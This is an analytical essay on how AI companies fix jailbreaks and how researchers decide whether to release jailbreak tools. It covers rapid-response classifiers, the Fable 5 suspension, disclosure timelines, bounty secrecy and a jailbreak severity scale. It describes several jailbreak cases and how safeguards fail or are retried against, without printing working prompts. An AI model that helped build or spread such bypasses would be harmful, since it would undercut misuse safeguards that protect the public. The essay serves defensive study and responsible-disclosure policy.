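### Blocking variants as well as the original

A company can block a published prompt by filtering for its exact words, but Shen and colleagues found that a small rewording can restore much of the prompt's effect. An automated tool can do this rewording for its user, so a useful fix has to stop prompts that nobody has written yet.

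Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to do this from very few examples. They argued that companies should stop relying on a perfect defence, since others had publicly broken even the best new ones within hours, and should instead get faster at learning from each successful attack. Their method has three steps:

1. The company finds one successful example of a jailbreak strategy.
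2. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The company trains its classifier on the imitations, together with ordinary harmless prompts.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, new jailbreaks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often (a more than 240-fold reduction). Altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier had never encountered, succeeded 93.6% less often (about a 15-fold reduction). The classifier refused very few additional harmless prompts.

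A classifier trained only on the original examples let through about 12% of attacks, counting both the original strategies and their variants. Adding the imitations to its training data cut that to 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well against the original strategies but noticeably worse against the variants.

These results probably overstate how well a fix would hold up against a released tool. The set of variants did not change, whereas a tool can keep searching for new ones after the company updates its classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a company responds may design jailbreaks to evade that response. The researchers also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is not always true.

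Piet and colleagues later tested a classifier that they retrained every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for a classifier that they never updated, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining worked because the handwritten jailbreaks in their data changed slowly. It can fail on a completely new kind of jailbreak, so they added a second check that combines a suspicious prompt with known harmful requests and tests whether a model complies. This check was better at catching prompts from two automated tools that were absent from the training data. But it also flagged 1% of harmless prompts, too many for a company to retrain on its results without human review.

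The most realistic figures come from a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor, where several of the researchers work, updates its safeguard classifier. Each new threat used to take staff 40 to 90 hours of work, and they could handle three or four a month. An automated system now takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over, though some of the threats were new harmful subjects rather than jailbreaks. An update begins only after staff have confirmed the problem and gathered at least 30 examples, so a jailbreak that nobody notices can keep working indefinitely.

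How much a one-day fix helps depends on the attacker's goal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its defences every 24 hours. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might get only a few answers before it stopped working, because they would spend most of the day on other parts of their plan. Someone building a weapon over several months would then need new jailbreaks repeatedly. A scammer, by contrast, could send hundreds of requests on the first day. Peng and colleagues add that fast fixes offer little protection where a single answer could cause great harm.

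### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented fix to a leading model. The company released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

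The Amazon report reached the US government, which on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Accounts of what led to the order differ. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence, so it is unclear when the company knew enough to start work on a fix.

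The jailbreak appears to have given attackers very little they could not get elsewhere. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, whose assessment appears on Simon Willison's Weblog, also thought Fable 5 had only done ordinary defensive work. Officials took the report more seriously and said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

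Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes the 99% figure to Anthropic, and neither account gives the number of attempts behind it. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

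The fix also affects ordinary users, because the new classifier wrongly blocks more requests for routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it has not published how much the false alarms increased. It plans to reduce them, as it has done with the model's biology classifiers. Each time a company loosens a classifier to reduce false alarms, it needs to check that old jailbreaks have not started working again.

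The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after ordering them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new classifier took at most 18 days after the order, since that period also included talks with officials and outside testing. Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because it could not sell its best public model until the government was satisfied.

The case shows that a company can repair a specific weakness within a few weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about misuse. Attackers could not use the jailbreak after 12 June because the model was offline, and Amazon's researchers had not released their method as a tool. If Anthropic had kept the model running while it worked on the classifier, it might have learned from its logs how many people used the technique and for what.

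The published success rate covers only the technique in Amazon's report, although other jailbreaks of Fable 5 were already known. CNAS notes that UK AISI developed one for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The bug-bounty operator 0DIN says in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) that 11 jailbreaks from its existing collection worked on the day Fable 5 came out. 0DIN published that count on 16 June, while the model was offline, so the count cannot show whether the new classifier also stopped those 11.

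### Known jailbreaks that kept working

A public jailbreak that a company does not fix can still work on its later models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a prompt posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request in their test when they asked directly, including requests about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but the jailbreak worked on all of them. The researchers estimate that an attacker would need about 15 minutes to do the same.

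DeepSeek could have blocked this prompt, at least for people using its own service. Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through the company's official API, where a classifier could have checked each request. The prompt therefore kept working both because of how DeepSeek ran its service and because open-weight models are hard to defend. When jailbroken, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

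The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to the maker of Grok in October 2025 may also have gone unfixed. He sent it to the email address that the company's bounty rules give for problems with its models. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the case in August 2026, he had received only an automated reply, but the company could have fixed the problem without telling him.

A company may respond to a jailbreak without showing that its fix worked. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. But UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

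Newer models tend to resist old jailbreaks better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on the more recent ones. 0DIN's count of known jailbreaks that still worked fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That is a large decline, though 0DIN's business depends on people finding jailbreaks, and its count does not measure how much harmful help each one gave.

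A new model's safeguards don't stop attackers from going back to older versions that the company still sells, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable 5 blocked their attempts to extract hacking skills. Improvements also vary by subject. Davies reports that UK AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A public tool could therefore stop working for weapons requests but still work for fraud.

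### How long dated fixes took

Few jailbreak disclosures give dates for both the report and the fix. The most useful public records come from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that passes reports of software flaws to the companies responsible and publishes notes about them. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covers a jailbreak known as "Time Bandit". CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025. OpenAI had mitigated the problem by then, so the fix took at most 45 days, but the note does not give its date.

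A second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' services. CERT/CC told five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the note on 25 April. It wrote that various companies had changed their services but did not name them. The note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture.

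Fix times are better documented for security flaws in AI products than for jailbreaks. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. Together, they could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The security company Aurascape reported another flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it within two weeks. A flaw that could have let attackers steal users' data took longer to fix. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* says that the security firm Radware reported it on 18 June 2025, and that OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

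| Problem | Company told | Known outcome | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | New classifier announced 30 June | At most 18 days after the order |
| "Time Bandit" jailbreak of ChatGPT | 16 December 2024 | Mitigated by 30 January 2025 | At most 45 days |
| Two jailbreaks of several services | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | Some companies had acted by 25 April | At most 50 days for those companies |
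| Universal jailbreak of Grok | October 2025 | Automated reply only | No known fix |
| Public jailbreak of DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | Still worked on V4-Pro in May 2026 | Not fixed by then |
| Session takeover in ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Fixed | One business day |
| Flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode | 4 August 2025 | Fixed | Within two weeks |
| Data theft through ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Fixed by early August | About seven weeks |

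The last three rows list conventional security flaws, not jailbreaks, so their fix times may be a poor guide to how fast companies fix jailbreaks. An engineer can often close a conventional flaw by correcting the code that allows it, whereas a classifier that guards against jailbreaks has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look much the same.

The table probably makes companies look faster than they are. A researcher who follows coordinated disclosure usually waits for a fix before publishing, and the company then has a reason to publicize the fix. If a company ignores a report, the researcher may never publish the date of the report, for fear of helping attackers. "Fixed" can also mean that the original prompt no longer works, even if small changes would make it work again.

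### Reporting channels and secrecy

Companies are sometimes slow to fix a jailbreak because the report never reaches the right team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and the maker of Grok exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead points people to feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no assurance that anyone would act on the report. Google says that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' method did in the laboratory.

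OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreak reports, but on restrictive terms. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only scheme that ran until 18 May that year. The company said limiting the number of participants would let it respond to each submission promptly. Both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction require participants to keep every finding secret, and Anthropic's requires this even after the jailbreak is fixed.

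Some secrecy is justified because a universal jailbreak is dangerous until the company has fixed it. But these terms have no end date, so outsiders cannot learn how long fixes take. The terms can also slow fixes at other companies. The two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's second note worked on services from several companies, and a researcher who had sold such a finding to one of them might not be free to warn the others.

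Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids most of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. After the government's order, Anthropic opened the channel, set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the channel because of outside pressure over Fable 5, and has no similar channel for chemical or biological weapons because it hasn't faced the same pressure there.

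Legal risk may discourage companies from replying at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could help people sue its developer for negligence. Researchers also face a risk, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the company's terms of use.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house to solve these problems. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a published standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Companies would have a limited period to fix the jailbreak before the researcher could publish. The clearing house would also pay rewards from a fund the companies provide and publish how long each model's fixes took. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a government version, which would also reproduce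 each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source program that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. But seven weeks after CERT/CC contacted the first companies for its second note, it could publish a statement from only one. A clearing house can make sure a company receives a report, but it would need support from regulators or customers to make the company act on it. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal.

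### Central fixes compared with software patches

When a software company releases a patch, its customers remain exposed until they install it, which often takes months. Phones have a further delay, because a fix may pass through several versions of the software before it reaches the owner. *Aftershock* (2026) followed fixes to the Linux kernel, the core software on which Android is built. The fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's monthly Android versions, and 39.3% had not arrived after 30 days. The median for releases on Google's Pixel phones was 181 days, based on only eight cases.

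An AI company avoids these delays, but its fix is usually less complete. A good patch removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, whereas a new classifier leaves the model's weakness in place and is meant to detect attempts to exploit it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released tool causes 40 extra misuses a day, or 14,600 a year, if nothing stops it. If the AI company after 18 days introduces a fix that blocks 99% of them, 720 misuses happen before the fix. Another 0.4 a day get through over the remaining 347 days, which adds about 139, for a total of about 860.

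Now suppose the flaw is in ordinary software and a patch is available on the first day. Every 30 days, half of the users who are still exposed install it, and misuse falls in proportion. The yearly total is then 40 × 30 ÷ ln 2, or about 1,730. If this patch also took 18 days to arrive, the total would be about 2,450.

| Invented example | Extra misuses in a year |
|---|---|
| Central fix after 1 day, blocks 99% | About 190 |
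| Central fix after 18 days, blocks 99% | About 860 |
| Central fix after 18 days, blocks 93.6% | About 1,610 |
| Patch on the first day, 30-day half-life | About 1,730 |
| No fix | 14,600 |

The third row uses the reduction that Peng and colleagues measured for altered jailbreaks. With that reduction, more than half of the misuse still happens after the fix. If a tool keeps producing variants, a company may therefore gain more from a broader fix than from a slightly faster one. Speed still matters, because a central fix that blocks 99% but takes 40 days does no better than the patch that was ready on the first day. The limit for the "Time Bandit" fix was 45 days.

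The example assumes the same amount of misuse every day. Attackers who used new Metasploit modules were often busiest the day after release, and if users of a jailbreak tool behave the same way, most of the damage could happen well before day 18. In that case, only a fix made before publication or within hours of it would prevent much harm. The example also treats all 40 misuses as additional, ignoring people who would have managed without the tool and those who switch to another model after the fix.

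Downloaded copies of an open-weight model resemble the last row of the table. DeepSeek could block the old jailbreak on its own service, but everyone running a private copy of V4-Pro could keep using it. But the number of extra misuses a day might be much smaller for such a model, because people who can run it themselves can often use an uncensored version instead.

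## How to weigh a decision to release

The developer of a jailbreak tool, who may share the decision with a reviewer or an employer, has to decide whether to publish it without knowing how much releasing it will change misuse. They can't measure that effect in advance, but they can find out most of what it depends on.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain most when they can apply the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Defenders gain most when an effective countermeasure is possible, somebody has the resources to develop it, and it can reach everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure habits of computer security. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because it leads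 to a patch, but some misuses of AI have no comparable remedy.

Jailbreaks of hosted models do have a remedy, but jailbreaks of downloaded open-weight models do not. Whether a particular tool favours attackers therefore depends on its targets, and an author can work through the decision by answering six questions:

1. Which models does the tool work on now?
2. What can an attacker do with the answers that they could not do before?
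3. Which attackers have no good substitute?
4. Can the companies concerned block what the tool produces, and how soon?
5. What would defenders gain from the code that a description would not give them?
6. What would show that the decision was wrong?

### Finding the answers

The author should test the tool on current models through the companies' own services, because that is where safeguard classifiers run. A low success rate per attempt is not reassuring if the tool can retry automatically. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests new models with attacks gathered in public contests, reported in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give an attacker a 69% chance of at least one success on the Google model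 and a 25% chance on the OpenAI model. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may ban the account before the twentieth, but retrying can still raise the attacker's chance of success above the single-attempt rate.

Jailbreak results on one model don't reliably predict results on another. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training and tested them on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. A prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one model was as reliable on another model, trained separately on the same data, in only 61% of cases. The models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the exact figure may not apply to those.

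CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on leading systems. A jailbreak can also fail on old models but work on new ones. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports one that got only vague or garbled answers from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because they were not capable enough to follow it, but succeeded on several of their successors. Testing a tool only on old models therefore doesn't show whether it is harmless.

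A specialist in the subject has to judge how useful the answers the tool elicits are. The author could send the same requests to an uncensored model and ask the specialist to compare the two sets of answers without knowing which model produced which. If the specialist sees no difference, the tool adds little for anyone who already knows about uncensored models.

To answer the third question, the author has to think about particular attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A group like that can already get some help from models without specialist software, so a released tool would matter to it mainly for models that its trained members cannot jailbreak.

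Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Some jailbreak will therefore always exist, but it may be hard to find. When deciding whether to release a particular tool, the useful test of a company's fix is whether the tool can still find jailbreaks afterwards. The tool's developer can check this by running it again, but a company that has received only a few sample prompts cannot.

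Some companies have also not adopted well-known defences. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, other developers already run every defence in it. A company whose model can be jailbroken with a collection of old techniques could probably copy one of these defences sooner than it could invent a new one.

Defenders can rerun an attack if they have its code, but not if they have only a description. MLCommons (2026), the consortium whose test suite Maple and colleagues describe, wants its attacks to exist as reproducible code so that others can check the tests and regenerate them. Maple and colleagues nevertheless keep their own code and prompts private. These positions are compatible if the code goes only to the people who need to check the tests. A tool's author should therefore name the defenders who would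 use the code and ask whether they could receive it privately.

The sixth question is easiest to answer honestly before the release, when nobody has a decision to defend. An author who publishes might write down that it would count against the decision if the tool's code turned up in a criminal product, or if harmful requests matching its output rose and stayed high. An author who withholds the tool might count that as a mistake if somebody else published an equivalent within a month, because the delay would have achieved little and left defenders without the tool. Neither sign of misuse would be conclusive. A criminal product built on the tool might have existed anyway, and the rise in requests would be visible only in a company's logs.

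### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The second and third questions resemble part of a draft scale that Anthropic published after restoring Fable 5 in July 2026 and is developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) explains that the scale is meant to measure a jailbreak's effects, not only whether one is possible.

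The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak that speeds up experts scores higher than one that helps only novices, and unreliable answers lower the score because the attacker has to work out which ones are right.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
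- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no foreseeable fix, combines dangerously with another known problem, or has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

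Anthropic illustrates capability gain with an example in which someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other model or tool could find the flaw, so the jailbreak is severe. The third is set in the present, when every scanner can detect Log4Shell. The model does the same thing, but the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 because the attacker has better alternatives.

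A score is therefore valid only for the date it was calculated. An author who discovers a jailbreak in March and wants to publish in September should score it again in September, because open-weight models may have caught up by then.

Publishing a jailbreak tool mainly raises discoverability and ease of weaponisation. If a researcher privately holds a difficult jailbreak of a strong model, and each axis is scored from 0 to 4, releasing a tool that automates the jailbreak would raise discoverability to 4 because anyone could download it. Weaponisation would become easier because the software would do work that used to take skill. Capability gain would stay the same because the release doesn't make the model any better at hacking.

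| Invented scores | Held privately | Released as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 13 |

All of the six-point rise comes from the release. Scoring a jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as if published, is more useful to an author than a single score, which mixes the danger of the jailbreak with the effect of publishing it.

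Adding the scores makes sense because each extra point multiplies the risk by a fixed amount, so adding points is the same as multiplying the factors behind them. This is also why zero capability gain needs its own rule. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm however many people have it, but a simple sum could still score it highly for being easy and public.

Two kinds of tool don't fit the pattern in the table. A toolkit that only collects public techniques mainly affects ease of weaponisation. It barely changes discoverability, because those techniques already have the full discoverability score. A tool that writes a new jailbreak for each request may also raise breadth, because its user can attempt every task even though each prompt may work on only one. An assessor who scored a single prompt would miss this, so the author should submit the tool itself for scoring.

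The scale covers only computer attacks, not ordinary fraud or chemical and biological weapons. It also has no axis for how long a jailbreak will work before it is blocked. Assessors can raise the level when no fix is near, but a jailbreak that a company will block tomorrow can get the same provisional score as one it will block in six weeks.

### Who does the scoring, and has anyone checked it?

AI companies have an interest in low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several leading developers, yet he and Barton-Cooper write that companies dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

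The draft scale also favours an argument Anthropic had just used in its own defence. During the dispute over Fable 5, the company said that other public models could find every flaw the reported jailbreak had revealed. If so, the jailbreak would have scored at or near zero for capability gain, however alarmed officials were. Measuring against existing alternatives is still the right approach, but the score depends on which alternatives the assessor includes, and an AI company should not make that choice alone for its own model.

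Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published totals. Resilient Cyber would rather move the scale to an outside body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws, called AIVSS. The post's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented among the founding members, alongside US government agencies, so AIVSS would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

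In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The clearest change is who backs the scale, since the Forum's members include OpenAI, which was not among the partners named for Anthropic's draft. Competitors could therefore end up describing the same jailbreak in the same terms, which would help a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models. The complaint about self-grading would remain, because the Forum belongs to the companies whose models are being graded.

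Even a neutral assessor's score can predict misuse badly. Anthropic's scale borrows from CVSS, the system that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research in which using CVSS scores alone to choose which flaws to fix worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based patching rules for federal agencies. Another system, EPSS, uses data on real attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

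Nobody has the data to build an EPSS for jailbreaks. Published investigations often leave out how the attacker got the model's help, so there is no list of exploited jailbreaks to compare with the scores. An AI company could start such a list by scoring each jailbreak when it is reported, then searching its logs a few months later to see which ones people had used for harm. Until then, a CJS level is a structured expert opinion about what could happen.

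*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes abilities that security researchers spent years studying but that never became practical threats. It recommends assessing attackers' circumstances and the likely damage as well as what a model can do. Resilient Cyber applies the same reasoning to where a model runs. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot may produce an embarrassing transcript, while the same jailbreak of an AI agent that controls a company's servers could shut the company down.

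These objections are good reasons not to let a score decide whether to publish. The axes are still useful as a checklist, especially for an author who has focused on how well a tool works and hardly considered who else could already do the same thing.

### Five ways to handle a tool

An author can publish everything, publish after a fix, share the code with vetted testers, describe the work without code, or withhold it. An author can also combine these choices and make most of them in stages. Code cannot be recalled once it is public, which is a reason to start with the narrowest release that still gives defenders most of the benefit.

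Publishing everything lets anyone check the work and use it. Small companies and independent researchers get the same access as large laboratories, and nobody has to decide who deserves it. Chang and colleagues came close to this by releasing their code, their trained models and a record of which prompts each model refused. They left out the models' answers and identified prompts by number and source instead of printing them. Their reasons, which correspond to the second and third questions, were that they had written no new jailbreaks and that anyone with enough computing power could train similar models from public material.

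Some people publish everything to embarrass a company into acting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list this among the reasons dissatisfied researchers go public, along with attention and revenge. Publishing everything may well speed up a fix, but attackers have a working tool until the fix arrives, and the people they harm had no part in the company's delay.

Publishing after a fix avoids that problem and loses very little when the target is a hosted model. The company hosting the model is usually the only defender who can stop the jailbreak for everyone, and it can receive the code privately. Publishing on the first day therefore gives attackers a working tool and gives most other defenders little they can act on. The main exception is a business that has built a product on the model and could add its own filter. If such a business runs an agent with access to valuable systems, the tool's author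 may need to warn it before the general fix is ready.

Rivasseau decided not to release the code for a jailbreak of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI until "it is useless and mitigations are appropriately in place". OpenAI responded to Rivasseau's report within days, Google did not reply, and Anthropic engaged only after Rivasseau contacted one of its researchers directly. Fable 5, which came out a few weeks later, no longer offered an option the jailbreak depended on. Rivasseau hopes the report contributed to that change but does not know whether it did.

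Because the published paper explains the method, withholding the code delays attackers only until they write their own version. Systems such as Jailbreak Foundry may shorten that delay.

Rivasseau made a different choice about releasing code than Chang and colleagues did, but both choices are defensible under the same procedure because their situations differed. Rivasseau had a new way to get past the safeguards of widely used commercial models, while Chang and colleagues worked with small research models and existing prompts.

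A promise to wait for a fix needs a time limit, or a company could prevent publication by never fixing the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that software security researchers traditionally agreed to keep quiet for a few months and could privately warn other affected companies during that time. If the limit passes without a fix, researchers can tell governments and the public that the jailbreak exists without releasing the code. This puts pressure on the company and helps attackers far less than releasing the code would.

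Sharing a tool only with vetted testers makes sense when many defenders need it and few attackers could build it themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. An author could give the tool to one member and ask it to pass the tool to the others. This does little for smaller companies outside the Forum, which often have the greatest need for a ready-made tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want members to disclose how much they use the agreement. Private copies can leak too, as happened with Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel C4.

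Describing a jailbreak tool without releasing its code can tell the public which models are weak while leaving attackers to do most of the work themselves. Gray Swan publishes its methods and each model's results, but keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in models' training data. This also denies attackers a ready-made set of prompts. More detailed descriptions offer less protection. A success rate and an account of which defences failed are enough for a customer choosing between models, but a competent programmer may find a list of steps as useful as code.

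The case for withholding a tool from the public is strongest when it unlocks seriously dangerous capabilities, most attackers have no substitute, and no fix is likely to last. The author can still give it to the affected company, but nobody else can then check the author's claim or test a defence against the tool, and someone who finds the same method independently may be less careful with it. Withholding also becomes less useful as other models gain the same abilities, so the author should set a date to reconsider.

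### Two invented tools

In the invented example below, one tool works only on old open-weight models and another works on a current, heavily restricted model.

| Question | Old-model tool | Restricted-model tool |
|---|---|---|
| What does it work on now? | Three open-weight models from 2024 | A leading hosted model, after six hours and $400 of attempts |
| What does it unlock? | Nothing an uncensored model lacks | Flaws in well-protected software that no freely available model can find |
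| Who lacks a substitute? | Almost nobody | Nearly everyone except specialists and governments |
| Can anyone fix it? | Not in downloaded copies | Probably within weeks, but the tool may find new variants |
| What does the code add for defenders? | Researchers can repeat and extend the tests | The company can test its fix on new jailbreaks |
| What would show a mistake? | Somebody makes it work on current models | An equivalent tool appears, or defenders suffer for lack of access |

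The old-model tool's capability gain is zero because uncensored models are free. That makes the tool CJS-0, so publishing everything is reasonable, even though the tool would look worrying on the fourth question alone.

Before doing so, the author should test the tool's existing prompts on current hosted models, since some jailbreaks transfer. The author should also run the tool itself against those models. A search program written for a 2024 model may find different prompts that work on a 2026 one, which would make the program more dangerous than the prompts it had already produced. If either test produces a working jailbreak, the description "works only on old models" is wrong and the author has to answer all six questions again.

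If both tests fail, the remaining risk is that somebody later improves the tool. The author can reduce this risk a little by leaving out parts that only connect the tool to commercial services, though that makes honest testing somewhat harder. An adapted version that jailbroke current models would be evidence against the release, though its maker might otherwise have adapted one of the many other public tools.

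The decision should be the opposite for the restricted-model tool. Suppose only a few specialist teams could previously jailbreak the model, and each attempt took them weeks. With the tool, many ordinary criminals could do it in six hours for $400. The capability gain is high, and publication would raise both ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Because no free model can do the same work, few of the new users could have got equivalent help elsewhere.

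The author should give the company the tool itself instead of a handful of prompts, and agree on a date for publication. Suppose the company trains a new classifier in three weeks and the author runs the tool again. If it finds another jailbreak in seven hours, the classifier blocks the old prompts but would delay attackers who have the tool by only an hour, so the code should stay private. If the search now costs $40,000, most criminals could not afford it, and the author can describe the weakness in general terms and share the code with vetted testers.

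From the start of this process, a paper about the restricted-model tool can report the cost, the success rate and the effect of the fix if it leaves out the steps. A reviewer who doubts the results can ask to see the code or a demonstration in confidence, so peer review does not require releasing the tool to the public.

If the company never replies, the author could still act without releasing the code, by passing the finding to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or to a government testing body, warning businesses that run the model as an agent, and announcing that the safeguards fail. The argument for keeping the code private would become much weaker if criminals began selling an equivalent tool, because attackers could then buy one while smaller defenders would still have no copy to test against.

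The answer would also change if an open-weight model could find the same software flaws. The tool's capability gain would then fall towards zero, as in Anthropic's third Log4Shell example, even if the company had never fixed the jailbreak. The author could then publish the code with little added risk from the jailbroken model, after checking that the code did not also break the company's newest model.
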